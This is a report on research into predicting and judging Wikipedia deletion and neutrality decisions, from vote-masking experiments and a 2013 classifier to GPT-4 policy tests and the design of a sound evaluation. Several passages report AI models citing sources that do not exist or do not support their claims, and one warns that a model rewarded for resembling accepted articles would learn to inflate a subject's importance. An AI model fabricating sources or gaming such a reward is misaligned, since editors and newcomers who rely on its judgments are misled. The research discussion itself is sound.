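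The discussion of the island in Kerala followed this pattern. The first voter chose Keep two hours after the nomination, and the forecast moved sharply towards Keep. Delete votes then moved it back towards Delete, though without much certainty. The first voter returned with a detailed reply and more citations, which tipped the forecast towards Keep again, and the article survived.

Editors who post repeatedly in a discussion usually lose. Those who contributed only once won 84.8% of their Delete votes and 66.7% of their Keep votes, while those who posted more than twice won fewer than half of their votes. This contradicts some earlier, smaller studies that suggested active participants do better. Yet the first post from a very active participant shifted the forecast nearly twice as much as a post from someone who contributed once.

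An early Keep vote may only reflect an obviously notable subject, and someone with a weak case may have to answer more objections. These findings are therefore not a reason for an agent to vote early and say little.

### Masking the votes for newer models

In 2025, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke made the task harder by asking models to choose among eight outcomes. They ran each model with the votes visible and with them masked. They used models from the BERT family and, unlike Mayfield and Black, fine-tuned them, adjusting the language model itself on deletion discussions.

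They report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases of that outcome that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the earlier *WiDe-analysis* experiments, the best model had a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.31 for "no consensus", which gives an F1 of 0.34. Averaging the F1 scores of all eight outcomes gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones, so a model can't score well by always answering Delete.

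The best model with visible votes, RoBERTa-Large, had an average F1 of 0.58 on English Wikipedia. With the votes masked, this fell to 0.52. The scores for single outcomes in *WiDe-analysis* show where the loss came from:

| Outcome | F1, votes visible | F1, votes masked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delete | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Redirect | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Merge | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Keep | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speedy keep | 0.44 | 0.32 |
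| Withdrawn | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No consensus | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Speedy delete | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Masking the votes hardly affects the score for Delete, presumably because editors who want a page deleted say so clearly in their reasons. The score for Keep drops by 21 points. With the votes masked, the model identified only 41% of the discussions that ended in Keep, compared with 74% when the votes were included. Either people who defend articles use less distinctive language, or their reasons depend more on sources that the model doesn't have access to. If the second explanation is right, an agent that learned from comments alone would be biased towards deletion.

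"No consensus" was very hard to predict, even when the votes were left in the text. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke found that the model split these discussions almost evenly among the right answer, Delete and Keep. Nobody votes for "no consensus", so the outcome has no distinctive wording, and two reasonable closers may disagree about whether one side has clearly won. These discussions are also longer than most. Masking the votes improved the results slightly, but the test set contained only 239 such discussions, too few to show that votes make the outcome harder to predict.

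Some other errors seem understandable. The model often confused withdrawn nominations with Keep, and in both cases the article stays. When the votes were hidden, it tended to confuse speedy deletion with ordinary deletion. Editors apparently give much the same reasons for both and differ mainly on how urgent the deletion is.

A general-purpose model did no better in 2024. *WiDe-analysis* gave GPT-4o a few example discussions and left the votes visible. GPT-4o reached 77% accuracy, close to RoBERTa's 79%, but its average F1 was only 0.45 because it did worse on the rarer outcomes. This result is weak evidence about current models.

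### A small sample, and other wikis

The most surprising result in Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's study came from SetFit, a method they trained on only 100 discussions instead of 12,963. SetFit pairs the labelled discussions and adjusts a language model so that those with the same outcome get similar vectors and those with different outcomes get dissimilar ones. Because 100 discussions yield 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, even a small sample gives the model many pairs to learn from. Logistic regression then predicts the outcome, as in the 2019 model.

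On English Wikipedia, SetFit scored 0.65 with votes visible and 0.57 with votes masked. It beat the fine-tuned models both times, although its language model was only about a third the size of the best of them. It also did better on Greek Wikipedia, which has few discussions to learn from. But fine-tuned models scored much higher on masked discussions from Spanish Wikipedia (0.85 against SetFit's 0.61) and Wikiquote (0.72 against 0.44).

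These scores need some caution. A representative sample of 100 English discussions would include about one withdrawn nomination and one speedy deletion, so the scores may depend heavily on which ones were sampled. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke leave repeated runs with different samples for future work. If the result holds up, it suggests that predicting outcomes from discussions takes very little knowledge of Wikipedia beyond what a language model already has.

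They also tested whether a model trained on one wiki works on another. For this test, they reduced the outcomes to Keep and Delete and left the votes visible. In the table below, columns give the training site and rows give the test site.

| Tested on | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikidata items | Trained on Wikidata properties | Trained on Wikinews | Trained on Wikiquote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
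| Wikipedia | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Wikidata items | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Wikidata properties | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Wikinews | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Wikiquote | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

On Wikidata, transfer worked better in one direction than the other. A model trained on discussions of properties (the kinds of fact that the site can record) did almost as well on items as a model trained on items. But the model trained on items scored 12 points lower on properties than the one trained on properties. The model trained on Wikipedia did better on Wikinews than the model trained on Wikinews, but Wikinews had only 63 discussions for training and 19 for testing.

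Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute the Wikiquote results to the distinctive character of its discussions, and note that it has few active editors. A mismatch in how the labels were coded could also produce these results. If the scores average the two outcomes, random guessing would get roughly 0.4 to 0.5. A score of 0.07 would then mean that the model was wrong nearly every time, and that reversing its answers would make it very accurate. Different customs would be more likely to push a model's score towards chance than so far below it. The scores are therefore weak evidence that Wikiquote's norms are unusual.

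Spanish Wikipedia is a more believable case of local custom. The best fine-tuned model for Spanish scored 0.88 with votes visible and 0.85 without them, a much smaller drop than in English. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke think Spanish editors state their reasons more explicitly. One discussion in their data consists largely of people calling the article irrelevant to an encyclopedia.

### Predicting the rule behind a vote

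A model that could predict the relevant policy as well as the vote would be more useful to a newcomer. Kaffee and colleagues trained models to predict a single comment's stance and the policy it cited, after removing the vote and the policy link from the text. They tried a separate model for each task, then a joint model that shares most of its workings between the two.

Training one model to predict both stance and policy seldom helped. In English, the joint BERT model matched the separate one on stance, with an F1 of 0.80, but its accuracy on policy fell from 76% to 72%. In German both scores fell, with policy accuracy dropping from 72% to 61%. Only Turkish stance prediction improved, from 0.48 to 0.54, on a test set of 202 comments. Kaffee and colleagues see this improvement as a sign that learning the policies helps when data are scarce.

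An accuracy of 76% on policy is well above the 55% or so that would come from always answering "notability". The human annotator, who was familiar with Wikipedia, also scored about 55%. The model seems to have learned which policy editors usually cite for a given complaint, which the annotator had not. But leftover wording may also help the model. When the link is removed from "Fails WP:NOTE", the comment still says "Fails", which editors say about notability more than anything else.

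Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke reached 86% accuracy when they included only the ten most common policies. Notability accounted for 70% of the comments in that set. The model's errors tended to involve notability and What Wikipedia Is Not, a policy so broad that it overlaps with several others.

Kaffee and colleagues present the predicted policy as a justification for the predicted stance. The justification is plausible, but nothing in the joint model makes the stance depend on the policy. When they examined which phrases drove the stance predictions, they mostly found other ways of stating the vote, such as "not enough" for Delete. An agent built this way could cite the right guideline without being able to tell whether the article met it.

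### Current models

A test from November 2026 shows how routine the basic task has become. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) took 250 deletion discussions from Mayfield and Black's corpus. For each discussion, they wrote one true and one false claim about the outcome, choosing from keep, delete, merge and redirect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a current language model, judged 97.4% of the 500 claims correctly without special training. Perplexity Decider, a model that scores fixed options instead of writing text, judged two more claims correctly, for a score of 97.8%.

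These figures can't be compared directly with the 93.5% from 2019, because guessing on true-or-false claims would be right half the time. A system that picked the right one of the four outcomes in 96% of discussions, and judged both claims accordingly, would score about 97.4%. The test also leaves out "no consensus", the outcome earlier models had the most trouble predicting.

Han and colleagues removed explicit statements of the result, but they don't say whether they also removed the bolded votes. If they didn't, the models may simply have counted the votes. Testing a current model on tied discussions with the votes masked would be much more revealing, but no such test appears to have been published.

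Other results in the same study hint that the models didn't need to weigh the arguments. DeepSeek was far less accurate on other kinds of debate, scoring 77.0% when predicting which side won a US Supreme Court case and 68.5% when predicting whether a reply changed an online poster's mind. Han and colleagues also designed a method that generates an argument from each participant's point of view, rates the strength of the arguments, and uses the ratings to adjust an initial prediction by Perplexity Decider. It raised overall accuracy across their six sets of debates, but on the deletion discussions it scored 97.8%, the same as Perplexity Decider alone. An older method, in which the model starts from a neutral position and invents its own arguments for and against each claim, scored 87.4%, or 83.6% with a further layer of arguments.

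## Judging a page from its text and the written rules

An editor reviewing a new draft can use the page and its footnotes, the written rules, and search results, but has no votes or arguments to read. A program from 2013 had even less information, yet it seemed to predict deletion almost perfectly.

### A classifier trained on deleted pages

In *Automated Decision Support for Human Tasks in a Collaborative System* (2013), Gelley and Suel tried to predict deletion without using any discussion. Only administrators can see deleted pages, so from October to December 2011 the researchers checked the list of speedy deletion candidates every 12 minutes and saved each new page. About a week later, they looked up which pages had been deleted. They collected pages from proposed deletion and AfD in a similar way.

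Their main program used 41 measurements of each page. These included the number of references, images and sections, the proportion of verbs, the reading level, how many people had edited the page, and how many results a search engine gave for its title. Several measurements described the page's creator, such as how long they had had an account, how many edits they had made, and whether administrators later blocked them. The program was a random forest of 40 decision trees. Each tree classified a page by applying a series of tests to its measurements, and the program combined the trees' results by vote.

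None of the measurements covered what a source said or who published it. Gelley and Suel counted references because they had no easy way to automatically check whether each one was relevant or reliable. Their count would have given the draft about a software company credit for its three unusable sources.

The table gives the program's precision and recall for deleted pages.

| Route to deletion | Deleted pages | Kept pages | Precision | Recall |
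|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speedy deletion | 2,444 | 1,381 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Proposed deletion | 991 | 2,036 | 98% | 71% |
| Articles for Deletion | 270 | 798 | 96% | 33% |

Scores are highest for speedy deletion, which is used for the most hopeless pages. Gelley and Suel left out vandalism and used only pages that administrators had deleted as advertising or because they gave no sign that their subject was important. Many such pages are still easy to judge. The new pages they collected from a single day included one about a car-washing company that a teenager had started over the summer holidays and another about a mythological race of trombones.

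The choice of kept pages also made the task easier. Since few speedy deletion candidates survive, Gelley and Suel took their kept pages from Wikipedia's existing categories. They matched the topics and included many short articles, but most of these articles were much older than the deleted pages and had had time to gather editors and links. They report about 97.5% accuracy on this dataset, which is consistent with the precision and recall in the table. On a set of only new pages, accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 72.7% for always giving the more common answer.

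Even the result for new pages is weak evidence that a program can judge notability, because measurements of the page's creator alone gave 92.8% accuracy. Gelley (2013) had already found in *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* that 76% of speedily deleted pages were created by people who had joined Wikipedia that day, compared with 22% of kept pages. A program that marks down newcomers will usually be right about pages like these, but it will tend to be wrong when a newcomer writes about a well-documented chemist.

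The AfD result is the most relevant one for disputed pages, since both the deleted and the kept pages had gone to a discussion. Going by the percentages, the program found about 89 of the 270 deleted pages and wrongly flagged about four of the 798 kept ones. It was therefore right about 83% of the time, while always answering Keep would have been right 75% of the time.

Gelley and Suel aimed for high precision because they thought it worse to flag a good article than to miss a bad one. They considered the AfD result good enough for a program that worked without supervision, and pointed out that Wikipedia's most prolific anti-vandalism bot ran at 99% precision and 40% recall. But later in the paper they suggested that they might use their program only for speedy deletion, because AfD decisions may need human judgement.

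The caution seems right, because precision depends on how common bad pages are. Suppose somebody ran the program on 10,000 established articles, 100 of which editors would delete if they discussed them. At the error rates from the AfD test, it would find 33 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 50 of the others, so most of its flags would be mistakes. The program might do better on ordinary articles, which are less doubtful than those that reach AfD, but somebody would have to test it on them to find out.

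Gelley and Suel also treated every deletion as correct. Deleted pages had about twice as many verbs as kept ones, perhaps because people who write about unimportant subjects tend to describe what the subjects do. But patrollers, the volunteers who check new pages, may delete pages in that style without looking into the subject. A program trained on their decisions would then copy the mistake, and authors could evade it by changing their style.

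### Notable subjects with poor first drafts

Gelley also found that 7% of the kept articles, about 97 of 1,386, had once been nominated for speedy deletion as not notable. All of them had since become ordinary Wikipedia articles.

The 7% figure shows that a new page can look hopeless even though its subject is notable. Of the speedily deleted pages, 47% had been on Wikipedia for less than ten minutes when somebody nominated them. But the 7% is not the share of nominations that were mistakes. To calculate that, a researcher would need to know how many of all the nominated pages were about notable subjects, including any that administrators deleted and nobody wrote again.

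References were not a reliable sign either. Of the kept articles, 44% cited no sources, compared with 77% of the deleted pages. To judge many of the kept articles fairly, reviewers would have had to search for sources themselves.

### Giving a model the policy

Unlike the 2013 program, a language model can read both a page and the text of a rule. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading both is enough for a model to apply the rule as editors do. They chose Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which is separate from notability. The experiments used 2024 versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

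The test passages came from edits that Wikipedia editors made between 2004 and 2019. Each edit provided a passage that the editor had found biased and the editor's corrected version. The models had to label 300 passages, half of them biased, as biased or neutral. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the model with no definition of neutrality, a summary of Wikipedia's policy, or a version that concentrated on biased language. They also gave it either no examples or ten correctly labeled passages on the same broad topic. The summary was only five lines long, with rules such as "Avoid stating opinions as facts", so the experiment did not test the full policy page and its explanations.

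| Accuracy | No definition | No definition, ten examples | Policy summary | Policy summary, ten examples | Biased-language rules | Biased-language rules, ten examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 57% | 56% | 53% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Mistral-Medium | 57% | 61% | 60% | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% | 61% | 60% |

Average accuracy was 58%. GPT-4 did four percentage points better with the policy summary than without it, but lost the gain when it also received examples. Each score has a standard error of about three points, and no difference between instructions was statistically significant for any model.

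More elaborate instructions hardly helped. The best result, 64%, came from giving GPT-4 twenty examples with a worked explanation of each answer. That score comes from only 90 passages, so its standard error is about five points. GPT-4 scored 61% when it wrote and refined its own instructions.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of passages as biased without examples and 59% with them, but its accuracy barely changed. Mistral-Medium called too many passages neutral, while GPT-4's errors were balanced. Two agents with the same rules could therefore differ in strictness, much as deletionists and inclusionists do, just because they run on different models.

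Many of the correct answers seem to have depended on a single telling word. The models easily flagged a passage that praised a novel's "brilliant" and "excellent" characterisation. But GPT-4 also flagged a passage that accurately reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. The model treated the insult as the writer's own opinion. A model could make a similar mistake about notability if it took words like "award-winning" in a draft as evidence that other people had written about the subject.

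Some passages that the models missed would puzzle a human reader. One was a sentence about people who can see across Lake Michigan on a clear day, which an editor had marked as biased. The reason may have been clear from the rest of the article, which the models were not given. Another editor might also have disagreed, since each label reflects one editor's decision.

An earlier check found that about 5.6% of the edits marked as corrections of bias were really something else. Ashkinaze and colleagues simulated these errors and found that their effect was less than one percentage point. The simulation does not address honest disagreement between editors, however, and the researchers say a panel of Wikipedia editors would have been the ideal comparison.

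### Rewrites that the public preferred

Ashkinaze and colleagues then told GPT-4 that each of 200 passages was biased and asked it to make the smallest changes that would fix the bias. They used four versions of the instructions. In two versions, GPT-4 wrote a critique of the passage and then used it to revise the passage. One version with the critique and one without it also warned GPT-4 to change as few words as possible.

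On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones editors had removed too. Not counting very common words, GPT-4 changed about 14 words per passage, mostly by adding words, while editors changed about four, mostly by deleting them.

An editor replaced "Unfortunately" in a sentence about a language spoken on Java. GPT-4 also removed the word, but it reworded the rest of the sentence too. Another passage called Mathew Brady a "noted" photographer. The editor deleted the adjective, but one of GPT-4's versions replaced it with a longer and no more neutral phrase about how widely people recognised Brady's contributions to photography.

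Warning GPT-4 to change little helped somewhat. Without a critique, the warning raised precision from 37% to 47%, but recall fell from 77% to 67%, meaning that GPT-4 made fewer unnecessary changes but missed more of the words that editors had objected to.

Ashkinaze and colleagues next asked 147 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot that allowed ties, they rated the two versions equally neutral in 21% of cases, but GPT-4 still led.

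One explanation is that the crowdworkers rewarded GPT-4 for correcting grammar and smoothing awkward phrases, which may also have made its versions seem more neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues also suggest that models write text people generally like because companies train them on human ratings. The editors' decisions reflect a narrower skill, which includes leaving alone text that does not break the rule.

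Sometimes, however, GPT-4's edit was easier to defend under the policy than the editor's. One passage said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat". Matching the editor's change is therefore an imperfect measure of following the policy, though a reasonable measure of whether a model has learned how editors behave.

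When an agent judges notability, it matters a great deal whose approval the developer used to train or test it. The public might well think a popular video-maker deserves an article more than an obscure chemist with two long obituaries, while editors, who would look at the coverage, might decide the opposite. An agent tuned to public ratings could become better at writing persuasive reasons for keeping an article but worse at predicting whether editors will accept them.

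### How far the neutrality result carries over

Neutrality and notability both have short official definitions that editors interpret through long practice. If a summary of the neutrality policy did not help a model agree with editors, a summary of the notability guideline might not help either. But the 64% figure does not apply to notability, because the tasks differ in ways that could make notability easier or harder to judge.

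Notability is harder to judge in that most of the evidence is outside the page. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose to study biased language partly because a model can detect it without external information. To judge the software company's draft, a model would have to read the three sources and find out whether the company had paid for any of them.

On the other hand, a whole article gives an agent more evidence than a sentence or two, and many subjects are clear cases. A page about a teenager's car wash has little in common with a page about France, while two versions of a biased passage may differ by a single word. Several people also take part in most AfD decisions, so the results depend less on one editor's taste.

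According to Ashkinaze and colleagues, Kolla and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Reddit, where each forum, called a subreddit, has its own rules and volunteer moderators. They gave a language model the rules of nine subreddits and asked it to find posts that broke them. The model passed 92% of the acceptable posts but caught only 43% of those that broke the rules. If half the posts had broken the rules, its accuracy would have been 67.5%, not far above the best neutrality score.

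Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT 3.5 correctly predicted 64% of moderators' decisions. This matches the best neutrality score only by coincidence, since the tasks and models were different. But in all three studies, general-purpose models of that period often disagreed with the people who enforced a community's rules.

The direction of the errors is less consistent. Kolla and colleagues' system was too lenient, while ChatGPT 3.5 was too ready to find bias on Wikipedia. Even a lenient system can waste moderators' time. If 50 of 1,000 posts broke the rules, a system with the error rates from the nine subreddits would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag 76 acceptable posts.

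In a related study of r/AskHistorians, a subreddit with demanding standards for answers, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that performance varied from rule to rule. Performance may also vary across the parts of the notability test. A model might easily recognise that a press release is not independent but still be poor at deciding how much coverage is significant.

### Jimmy Wales asks ChatGPT about a rejected draft

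404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reported that Wales tried a language model on a draft in July 2025. Reviewers had rejected the draft several years earlier. Somebody tried to improve it and resubmitted it, and a reviewer used a helper script to send the same standard message. Wales compared this to being told "Computer says no". The forum user brucethemoose later quoted much of Wales's explanation.

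Wales could not work out what the rejection referred to, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and asked for advice. He thought the answer was "pretty good", and suggested that a note written by AI might help new editors more than a template. He agreed that a personal reply from a volunteer would be better, but said that volunteers have too many drafts to write one for each.

Other editors found policy errors in the answer. ChatGPT had recommended using press releases from Harvard Business School as sources, although the guideline does not count press releases as independent. Editors also complained that ChatGPT confused notability with the requirements of verifiability and due weight. Verifiability means that readers can check a claim in a reliable source, and due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

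A less clear complaint, in the passage that brucethemoose quoted, is that ChatGPT recommended a source "that isn't included in the draft article". A good reviewer might do that too, since editors are supposed to look for sources beyond those a draft cites. But Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) summarised the problem as ChatGPT citing sources that did not exist, which would be a serious fault.

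One editor worried that even if the advice were wrong only 5% of the time, newcomers would learn a distorted version of the rules and repeat it to others. The newcomers Wales wanted to help are particularly at risk, because they could spend weeks collecting press releases on advice that an experienced editor would have immediately recognized as wrong.

This was one answer about one draft, so it can't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. Wales also doesn't mention giving ChatGPT the relevant rules. A commenter on Slashdot suggested including the policy pages or letting the model look them up. That would probably have prevented the mistake about press releases, but it might not have helped with a vague term like "significant".

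### Notable subjects with unsupported text

In 2025, Wiki Education, which runs the programme for university students, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them, all from after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

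They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the claims in the text. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

Some of these articles were about notable subjects even though most of their text failed verification. The staff cut these down to stubs (very short articles) instead of trying to get them deleted. They proposed deleting others that they thought were beyond saving, and in several cases other editors objected and stopped the deletion.

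A model that read only these pages might accept the text because it sounded plausible and the references were real. It could also recognize that the text was unreliable and recommend deletion, even though the subject deserved an article. A source that does not support a particular sentence may still discuss the subject in depth, so an agent has to check separately whether the source supports the text and whether it is evidence that the subject is notable.

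The notability verdicts came from Wiki Education's staff rather than from deletion discussions, and students on a course may choose better subjects than other newcomers. The finding therefore can't show how often AI-written articles in general are about notable subjects.

Students in seven of Wiki Education's classes also reported on their use of AI tools in late 2025, and 87% of the 102 responses described the tools as helpful. Some students had asked a model to find sources or check a draft against a list of requirements. But students who don't yet know how editors apply the requirements may find wrong answers as helpful as right ones.

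Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reported that chatbots still frequently cited sources that did not contain the claims. The organisation was looking for an automatic way to compare claims with their sources. In June 2026, Wales told the news agency AFP that fabrication had become less common in newer models but was still "very, very bad" (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

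These reports are about writing articles, and a model that writes unreliable text might still be good at judging sources. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that asks a current model to search for sources and decide whether subjects are notable, then compares its verdicts with those of experienced editors. The low scores from 2024 do not settle how such a model would do, because the models tested then were weaker and could not look anything up.

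### What a sound test would look like

The test should use pages that reached AfD after the model's training data ended. The archive of discussions is public, so a model may have seen the verdict on any older page. Researchers could save each page as soon as somebody nominates it, as Gelley and Suel did, and remove the deletion notice. The model should then give its answer before the discussion closes.

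The model would need to search the web, as a human nominator is expected to do, but an unrestricted search could lead it to the deletion discussion. Blocking Wikipedia and sites that copy it would prevent this. Researchers could supply saved copies of the written rules, so that the model has the same guidance as an editor. They should also keep copies of the sources it finds, because web pages change.

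The model must not see the votes or the nominator's argument, or the test goes back to predicting an outcome from a discussion. It should not see the creator's name or editing history either, given how much the 2013 program relied on them. A second run with the creator's name and history restored would show how much the model's verdicts depend on who wrote the page.

A test should score close cases separately, because a model can do well on a test made up mainly of pages that clearly don't deserve an article and still be no use on the pages editors argue about. The test should also include ordinary articles that nobody has nominated for deletion, since an agent that reviews new drafts will see many subjects that are plainly notable.

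Researchers could find out which cases are close by asking six experienced editors to judge each page independently, using the same information and search tools as the model. They could compare each editor's verdict with the majority of the other five, and compare the model's verdict with the same majorities. If editors matched the majority 80% of the time and the model did so 79% of the time, the model would perform about as well as a typical editor.

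Perfect agreement is impossible on some pages. Suppose 60% of experienced editors would keep an article. Two editors chosen at random would agree about it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and no model could match a randomly chosen editor more than 60% of the time. If 95% of editors would keep the article, those figures rise to 90.5% and 95%. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be the best possible score on pages like the first, but a poor one on pages like the second.

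A model can indicate that a case is close by giving a probability of Keep. One way to score that probability is to take the squared difference between it and an editor's verdict, counting Keep as 1 and Delete as 0. Lower scores are better. On the page that 60% of editors would keep, a forecast of 60% averages 0.24, while an overconfident forecast of 95% averages 0.36.

The test would have to be fairly large. With 300 close cases and an accuracy of around 60%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a lead of five points over another model could easily be luck. With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. Getting six experienced volunteer editors to judge that many pages would be difficult, so researchers might have to give each editor only a portion.

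Researchers should record the official outcome of each discussion as well as the panel's verdict. The outcome depends partly on who happens to take part, so a model could agree with the panel and still predict outcomes poorly. A developer who wants an agent to advise newcomers on whether their drafts will survive needs to know how often the model matches each.

Running the model with and without the written rules, and with and without web search, would show what each contributes. The model and the editors should also assess every source separately for significant coverage, independence and reliability. Otherwise, a model that rejected the software company's draft because it sounded promotional could get the same credit as one that identified the problem with each source.

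Researchers could also test this by altering pages. They could rewrite a draft in much better prose without changing its sources, and the model's verdict should stay the same. They could then keep the prose but replace two detailed, independent articles that the draft cites with paid profiles of the same length. If no other good sources existed, a model that had learned the norm would change its verdict.

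## Ways to learn a norm from past decisions

Of the six main methods for learning a community's standards from its decisions, researchers have tried only two on Wikipedia, one on deletion discussions and one on damaging edits. They tested the other four on Reddit comments, social media posts or chatbot answers, so how well those would work for notability is unknown.

An invented case makes the methods easier to compare. An editor nominates for deletion an article about a guitarist who plays in and around one town. The article cites three short notices from regional newspapers: a concert preview, a four-sentence album review and an item about a local award. Nobody finds better sources. The newspapers are reliable and independent, but the guideline doesn't settle whether three short notices amount to significant coverage.

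### Reasoning from similar cases

Judges in common-law countries decide new cases partly by comparing them with old ones. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this into a procedure that a person or a language model can follow. A program converts every past case into a vector and retrieves the 15 whose vectors are closest to the new case's. The person or model then marks each as a precedent, or as inapplicable because some important circumstance differs. The program adopts the most common decision among the precedents, or the closest precedent's decision if there is a tie.

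For the guitarist, the program might retrieve 15 discussions of local musicians. Suppose the model accepts seven as precedents, of which four ended in Delete and three in Keep. The answer by majority vote is Delete, and anyone who doubts it can read the seven cases. But the vote would have been tied if the model had rejected one of the four deletions, so the answer depends on whether the model accepts a single old discussion.

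Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with following written guidelines. One task was to keep or remove comments from three subreddits, scored against the moderators' actual decisions. The other was to predict how each of two groups of people would rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. In four of the five groups, GPT-4 Turbo was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with guidelines, and people were 16.0 to 23.3 points more accurate.

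The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers who was at fault in a quarrel. Neither gain there was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents have less to clarify there because its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments. Some of the human results also come from very small samples, such as the single batch of ten comments for r/Coronavirus.

Precedents helped people mainly when they were binding. Participants also gave a verdict that didn't have to follow the old cases they had read. In the four groups where the full procedure helped, these verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on the guidelines. This is awkward for Wikipedia, where old deletion discussions are not binding. An agent that followed precedent strictly could predict editors' decisions well, but still annoy editors if it argued that way in a discussion.

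In the guitarist's case, the program is most likely to go wrong when it retrieves past decisions. A search for similar text will find other guitarists, but the program needs to match cases by how much detail the notices contain. A deleted biography of a potter with three short notices may be a better precedent than a surviving biography of a guitarist with two long profiles. The deletion archive contains neither the articles nor their sources, so the program often couldn't tell how detailed the coverage was.

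Precedents can also make a model more lenient. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) used the five nearest decisions from the same subreddit to shorten the list of rules a model had to consider. This raised the better model's accuracy from 53.6% to 58.2%, where always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%. The model cleared 87.6% of the acceptable cases, up from 63.2%, but named the right rule in 28.7% of the violations, down from 43.9%.

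### Training on outcomes

Fine-tuning stores what the model learns from past cases in its weights. The model reads a case and gives each outcome a probability, and the developer's program then adjusts the weights to make the recorded outcome more likely. A common measure of the error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome. If the model puts the guitarist's chance of deletion at 70% and editors delete the article, the error is 0.36. If they keep it, the error is 1.20, and the weights change more.

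Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke trained models on Wikipedia's deletion discussions, so the models would have no input for the guitarist until somebody had commented. Adapting a model to informal online writing did not help. On English Wikipedia, with the votes visible, a version of RoBERTa adapted to Twitter had an average F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary version of the same size.

Communities with different standards can have separate models. *MoMoE* (2025) describes small language models that each specialise in one subreddit. They are trained with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which has 16 million weights, matrices of *MoMoE*'s width, 16, would add only 2 × 4,000 × 16 = 128,000. With so few added weights per model, Wikipedia could have one for musicians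 and another for villages.

*MoMoE* trains these models on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable comments. This stops a model from always giving the more common answer, but it distorts the probabilities. If a model trained on equal numbers of kept and deleted articles gives the guitarist a 50% chance of deletion, that estimate is too low, because 74% of discussions in Mayfield and Black's sample ended in Delete. Multiplying the model's odds of 1 to 1 by 74 ÷ 26, or about 2.8, corrects the estimate to 74%.

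A fine-tuned model outputs only a probability, so an editor can't tell whether it reacted to the thin coverage or to the word "local". It is also hard to update. In 2017, editors stopped presuming that secondary schools were notable. A system that retrieves precedents could have dropped the earlier school decisions the same day, but a fine-tuned model would have needed retraining, and at first there would have been few new decisions to train it on.

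### Treating acceptance as a preference

Another approach is to learn from comparisons. Each item gets a score *s*, and the probability that the community prefers item A to item B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Training raises the scores of items that the community accepted and lowers those of items it rejected. If the guitarist's article scores 0.3 and a deleted article about a drummer scores −0.7, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 73%. Adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. The scores can therefore rank articles, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff between Keep and Delete.

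Most systems of this kind learn from pairs of items that developers pay people to compare. Two papers from March 2026 use a community's ordinary behaviour instead. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) builds its pairs from citations. One model learns to predict which item in a pair the research community received better, and a second model is then rewarded for producing work that the first rates higher.

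The second step would be risky on Wikipedia, because a model rewarded for writing articles that resemble accepted ones would learn to make the guitarist sound important without adding any coverage.

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, do without rejected examples. They assume that the replies a community accepts in similar situations will have similar vectors, so a new reply is more acceptable the more accepted replies lie near it. To score a reply *x*, their program finds the *k* most similar past conversations and takes the accepted replies *x*_j from them:

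density(*x*) = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ exp(−distance(*x*, *x*_j)² ÷ 2σ²)

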